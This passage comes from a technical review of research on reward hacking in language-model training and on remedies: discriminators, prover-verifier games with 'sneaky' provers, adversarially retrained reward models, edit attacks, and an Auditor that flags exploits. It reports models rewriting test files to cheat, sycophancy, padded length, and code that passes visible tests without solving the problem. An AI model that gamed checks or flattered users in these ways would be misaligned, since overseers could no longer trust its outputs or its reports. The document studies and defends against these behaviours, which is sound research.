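In the number puzzles, the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by rewriting the test file. Models trained only to pass the tests cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Models trained with the discriminator as well cheated 1% of the time. Their accuracy on the original tests was close to that of a model trained on tests it could not edit.

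The result is surprisingly good given that 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, the ideal discriminator scores a cheating answer at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one at 0.64. But if only 1% cheat, it scores a cheating answer at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 and an honest one at 0.48. The ideal discriminator would therefore push the policy back towards cheating 10% of the time.

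One possible reason this didn't happen is that half of the negatives came from a store covering all of training. Cheating had briefly become common around step 30, so examples of it probably stayed in the store. The discriminator's treatment of cheating depended only on how often it occurred in each collection, so if cheating had been more common in the demonstrations, the discriminator might have helped preserve it.

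Multiplying the two rewards was important. Suppose the discriminator gives a cheating answer 0.05 and an honest but wrong answer 0.5. Adding the rewards gives the cheating answer 1.05 and the honest one 0.5. Multiplying them gives the cheating answer only 0.05, while an honest answer that passes gets about 0.5. In the experiments, adding worked about as well as multiplying for bug fixes but clearly worse for the puzzles.

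### Keeping a musical accompanist from repeating itself

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes come next (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*). The main reward came from learned models that rate how well the chords fit the melody. A policy can get high ratings by repeating a few safe chords. One musician said an earlier system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

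The researchers added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in a collection of songs. Its only input is the chords, so it can't measure whether they suit the melody. After a short warm-up, the discriminator trains only when the average reward it gives the policy exceeds 1, which corresponds to a score of about 0.63. It therefore stays fixed until the policy learns to fool it.

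The table shows results for melodies from new songs. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity estimates the effective number of different chord patterns.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| All rewards except the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| All rewards | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

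The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The gain also appeared across three random seeds, on a song collection the model had not trained on, and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Likelihood training alone produced varied output that fit the melody poorly.

The discriminator's contribution depended on the other rewards. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the discriminator's reward, harmony fell to 0.456 and diversity did not improve. The only rewards a program could check exactly were four simple penalties, for invalid output, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord too often. Without these penalties, but with the discriminator still in use, the policy produced sequences that were not valid chords, although no song in the collection contains such sequences. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought harmony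 back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1.

The discriminator learned enough about real chord sequences to discourage monotony, but it did not reliably reject nonsense. The experiments don't show whether it would accept good chords from another program. Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it significantly higher than the earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. The earlier system had trained on fewer songs and lacked another term that encourages variety, so the discriminator may not be the only reason for the higher ratings.

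## Reward models retrained on the flaws an adversary finds

When a discriminator treats every policy output as a negative example, its labels become less accurate as the policy improves. A more selective method searches for answers that the reward model overrates and retrains it on them, using labels that come from neither the adversary nor the reward model. These labels can come from an answer key or from people who judge the policy's latest answers. Some researchers have used cheaper substitutes, such as a second reward model.

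### The preference loss

Write R(x, y) for a reward model's score of answer y to prompt x. In each pair of answers that a judge has compared, $y_w$ is the preferred one and $y_l$ the rejected one. The usual loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\bigr)\right],$$

where σ, the same function as in noise-contrastive estimation, turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$. If judges prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, the ideal gap is log 4, or about 1.39, however often the two answers appear in training. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, gives an item a lower score as it becomes more common among the negatives. With accurate labels, the preference loss gives a reward model no reason to mark down a good answer just because the policy now produces it often.

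Training widens the gap, which is the better answer's score minus the worse one's, with a strength of 1 − σ(gap). If the reward model scores the better answer 2 points higher, the strength is 0.12. If it scores the worse answer 2 points higher, the strength is 0.88, about seven times as much. An overrated answer is therefore a very effective training example, but a wrong label on one does correspondingly more damage.

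### Over-optimisation

A reward model's training loss directly constrains its scores only for the answers in the comparisons, and a policy in training soon writes different ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from the gold model's labels and were then used to train policies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold reward rose at first and then fell, even while the smaller model's score kept rising, an effect called over-optimisation. A penalty on moving away from the starting policy did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from it.

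More comparisons delay the fall, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation s. They proved that a policy's average gain over its starting point is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

K is the policy's KL divergence, in nats, from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of n Gaussian draws is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. If p is 0.01, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the ceiling from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the reward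 model's errors.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. The proof assumes that whoever picks the comparisons knows nothing about the rewards. An adversary picks them by looking for the reward model's mistakes, so the theorem doesn't show whether adversarial comparisons are more useful than ordinary ones.

### An answer key

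Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked with grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can compare a solution's final answer with the known one. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores them. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Each round has three steps:

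1. Train the verifier with the preference loss to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles, which the prompt assigns. The "helpful" role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that it scores highly.
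3. Put some of the new solutions into the verifier's training data, and restart both models from their original weights.

Later verifiers train on different solutions than earlier ones, but the number of solutions per problem stays the same in every round.

Kirchner and colleagues tracked the verifier's progress with measures other than plain accuracy, including how long a new attacker needed to fool it. As attackers, they trained provers that had only the sneaky role, using three reward rules, two of which were not used in the verifier's training. Over five rounds, the attackers generally needed more and more training steps. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. Against a verifier with a thousandth, two of the three attacks still succeeded until round 4.

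The other measure was how often the verifier gave its highest score to a correct solution when half the solutions in a set were correct and half were incorrect. It did so more often in later rounds. Each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so some of this improvement may have come from clearer solutions.

The verifier did better against new attackers than KataGo, which failed a similar test. But these attackers came from the same family of models as the training adversary and had limited time. Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks far from complete.

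After the first round, most correct solutions in the training data come from the helpful role and most incorrect ones from the sneaky role. If the two roles write differently, a verifier can get the labels right by recognising the style instead of finding the mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. It did so almost perfectly at the end of the first round but performed close to chance throughout the last.

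The rule for rewarding provers seems to have affected how robust the verifier became. Under the rule that worked best, any solution with a below-average verifier score earned −1, whether or not it suited the prover's role. The sneaky prover therefore had to be convincing first, which limited how far it could develop its own style. Under another rule, solutions that suited the prover's role earned their verifier score, and the rest earned a fixed low reward. The two roles then remained easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the difference in style caused this, though they did not test it by changing the style alone.

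They also tried training without roles. The prover maximised the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The verifier then trained on equal numbers of the prover's correct and incorrect solutions. This is closer to ordinary reward-model training, and the verifier has no role to recognise. Over-optimisation generally took longer to appear in later rounds, but resistance to the other kinds of attacker improved only in some cases.

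In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer as on solutions from a less optimised one. With the game, their accuracy and speed on the helpful prover's solutions improved from round to round, and by the end those solutions were as easy to judge as the original prover's. The helpful prover's correctness improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

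The sneaky solutions became harder for the contractors to judge as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A program assigned the verifier's labels, so these solutions couldn't corrupt them. If hurried people had assigned the labels, the adversary's progress could have produced more and more mislabelled examples.

Even the answer key is an imperfect way to label solutions. It checks only the final number, so a solution that reaches that number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. Most requests to a chat assistant have no answer key.

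### Fresh judgements on the policy's answers

Developers of chat assistants often repeat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect new judgements on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The policy acts as the adversary, since its training steers it towards answers the reward model overrates. Both answers in each new pair come from the same policy, so the reward model cannot use authorship to predict which one the judge preferred.

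*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) covers four rounds of this process with small language models. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. The reward models trained on these labels had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, provided each round's policy training restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every variant of the method.

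Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to use the labels:

- **The latest labels only.** The reward model trained on the same number of prompts as in the first round, but on answers from a newer policy. This still clearly improved on the first round, which suggests that labels are worth more when they cover what the policy currently does.
- **A sample of labels from all rounds**, with the total kept constant. This did slightly better than the latest labels alone.
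- **All the labels so far.** This did best, particularly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its starting point.

Replaying old examples had prevented forgetting in some GANs, but here the constant-size sample brought only a small gain, which suggests that forgetting was a minor problem. Keeping all the examples probably helped mostly because it provided up to four times as many labels. Averaging the scores of old and new reward models brought no clear benefit at the smaller size.

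The policy was harder to repair than the reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, an over-optimised policy often failed to recover, even with an improved reward model. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable, but it limits how far the policy can improve.

Comparing average scores also missed some of the remaining disagreement between the two reward models. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of scores and found that they diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough. The labels were unusually good because they came from a gold reward model, which applies the same standard every time. Human judges are less consistent, and a policy may learn to mislead them.

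### Disagreement between reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which labels its negatives without human judges. It trains an adversarial policy to write answers that one reward model, the target, rates highly and another, the comparison model, rates very low. Write $R_t$ for the target's score and $R_c$ for the comparison model's. The adversary solves

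$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_t(x,y)-\lambda R_c(x,y)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_t(x,y) > T(x).$$

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues rescaled both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that the target scores at 1 and the comparison model at −2 earns 1 + 20 = 21. An answer that both models score at 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18. The adversary is therefore rewarded mainly for finding answers that the comparison model scores very low, as long as the target scores them above T(x).

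An answer then becomes a negative only if the target's score exceeds T(x) and the disagreement, $R_t - \lambda R_c$, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's answers. Each negative is the rejected half of a pair, and the preferred half is an answer from the starting policy that the target rates above average.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

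The method depends on disagreement being a reliable sign of low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model and two smaller models trained on its labels, which differed only in their random seed. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward for ordinary answers from the starting policy (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the adversary's answers. The filter keeps only extreme cases because disagreement is a fairly good warning sign there but useless for ranking ordinary answers.

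Four people also compared adversarial answers with ordinary ones for three leading reward models. They agreed that the adversarial answer was worse in 100% of cases for one model, 83% for another and 79% for the third. If the pairs used for retraining were similar, up to a fifth might have had no clearly worse answer, though some of those would be ties.

With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF. The best policy was only slightly better, so the main benefit was stability. Bukharin and colleagues also compared Adv-RM with a method that adds easy negatives by pairing good answers with random answers to other prompts. That method was a strong alternative, but training was more stable with Adv-RM. The full Adv-RM procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

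On RewardBench, a standard collection of preference tests, the retrained reward model scored 83.99%, compared with 83.29% for the ordinary one. It gained about three percentage points on difficult chat questions and lost about one on easy ones, so the adversarial pairs did not visibly harm ordinary accuracy. But the researchers used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so these scores may be somewhat too high.

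Bukharin and colleagues trained a new adversary against each retrained reward model, which is a better test than replaying old attacks. But every adversary had the same objective, so one that searches differently might still succeed where these failed. The adversaries also can't reveal a flaw that the two reward models share, because the objective discourages them from writing answers that both models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation.

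The two answers in each pair also come from different sources, the preferred one always from the starting policy and the rejected one always from the adversary. A reward model could therefore learn to mark down anything unlike the starting policy's usual writing, just as the caption models learned to mark down altered captions. Testing for this would require hard positives, such as excellent answers in an unfamiliar style. RewardBench covers ordinary good answers, and the small gain in the best policy's quality doesn't show whether the reward model learned this shortcut.

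Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in image classification. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest training images when it had trained on them, but on almost none when they were left out of training. Leaving out the 10,000 hardest images raised accuracy on attacked test images from 51.80% to 53.36%, so the network had apparently memorised those images without learning anything that helped it resist attacks on new ones.

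### Edits that should not raise a score

Some labels follow from how a program changes a text. Inserting an unrelated sentence into an answer shouldn't improve it, and neither should scrambling some of its letters. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used this idea to train reward models and two kinds of search model. For most kinds of edit, they added a penalty of

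$$\max\{0,\ R(x,y_{edited})-R(x,y)\}^2$$

to the usual loss. The penalty is zero when the edited text scores the same as the original. Unlike the altered captions, these examples therefore don't reward a model for scoring every altered text lower.

Tamber and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of edit protected against others. For the three kinds of word or character edit in the table, a program kept editing a rejected answer until the answer outscored the preferred one or the program reached 512 steps. The table shows how often this succeeded against the reward models, with the average number of steps in brackets. For inserted sentences, it shows how often the insertion raised a good answer's score. The combined method used simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small shifts to the model's internal representation of words.

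| Training | Simple word and character edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
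| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

None of these training methods used swaps suggested by a language model, so the column for those swaps is the best test of protection against unseen flaws. The combined method made the attacker take about 70% more steps, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated the weakness to them and helped moderately against word edits, but training on word edits did little against inserted sentences.

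Protection carried over less well in rerankers, which sort search results. An inserted sentence raised a relevant passage's score 21.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.0% after training on simple edits. Training on inserted sentences cut this rate to 0.2% but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with word edits.

Tamber and colleagues also trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, which is close to training on hard positives. This gave little protection, and they left it out of the combined method.

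The combined method barely changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference tests, from 63.3% to 62.9%. In RLHF, it produced policies that stayed closer to their starting point. A language model judge preferred their answers to those of ordinary RLHF policies by 46.1% to 39.9% in one setting and 46.3% to 42.6% in another, with the rest tied. The training examples came from fixed kinds of edit, not from a policy in training, so these results are modest evidence that the protection extended to flaws the policy would otherwise have exploited.

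### A separate auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the Auditor, to detect when a policy is exploiting the reward model, and leaves the reward model itself unchanged. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. A policy called the Hacker trains to get high rewards while keeping that probability high, and the Auditor trains on the Hacker's current answers and on older ones that had fooled it.

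The positives are preferred answers from the original data that also pass a task-specific check. Since some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, a filter decides which ones become negatives. It computes

$$S = (1-C)\,G.$$

G is how much more reward the Hacker's answer gets than the preferred answer, divided by how much more the preferred answer gets than the rejected one. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, G is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations, from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, and is 1 if they match. In this example, S is 0.2 if C is 0.9 and 1.8 if C is 0.1. The filter therefore selects answers that get an unusually high reward for something other than what distinguished the preferred answer.

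The trained Auditor then reduces each reward R in ordinary RLHF to R × A^γ, where A is the Auditor's output. A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits with similarly high rewards. With γ = 2, an answer keeps 79% of its reward if A is 0.89 and 4% if A is 0.21.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), excessive length, and code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. The table shows results for one of three language models. The fourth row is a control in which the researchers retrained the reward model on answers from the same Hacker, but without the Auditor.

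| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length in tokens | Gaming of tests | Code that passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

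Retraining on the Hacker's answers reduced all three flaws more than Adv-RM did, but it also reduced helpfulness somewhat. Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM misses flaws like these because its two reward models share the biases of their training data. The Auditor did better than retraining, which they attribute to its monitoring continuously, whereas retraining repairs the reward model only once. But the Auditor also stays fixed during RLHF, so its advantage may instead come from reading the activations, which contain information that the final score leaves out.

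The Auditor might have learned only to measure C, the comparison of directions in its own filter. Beigi and colleagues tested this on genuine answers with low C and exploits with high C. The Auditor's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it was not relying mainly on this shortcut. It could still have been detecting who or what wrote each answer, because the positives came from the preference data and the negatives from the Hacker. But an Auditor that rejected machine-written answers would probably have made RLHF much less effective, and the policies trained with the actual Auditor remained helpful.

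Beigi and colleagues trained each Auditor on a single flaw, then used it in RLHF on all three tasks to test whether it also protected against flaws it wasn't trained on.

| Flaw used to train the Auditor | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gaming of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Gaming of tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

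An Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced excessive length almost as well as one trained on length, and the reverse was nearly true. Protection carried over much less from test gaming to the other two flaws, or from them to test gaming. The policies in this experiment were undergoing ordinary RLHF, which is a milder challenge than a new Hacker trying to evade the finished Auditor.

Beigi and colleagues also note that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data. If the original judges had consistently preferred flattery, the direction from rejected to preferred answers would point towards flattery. The Hacker's flattering answers would then have a high C, so the filter would tend to keep them out of the negatives.
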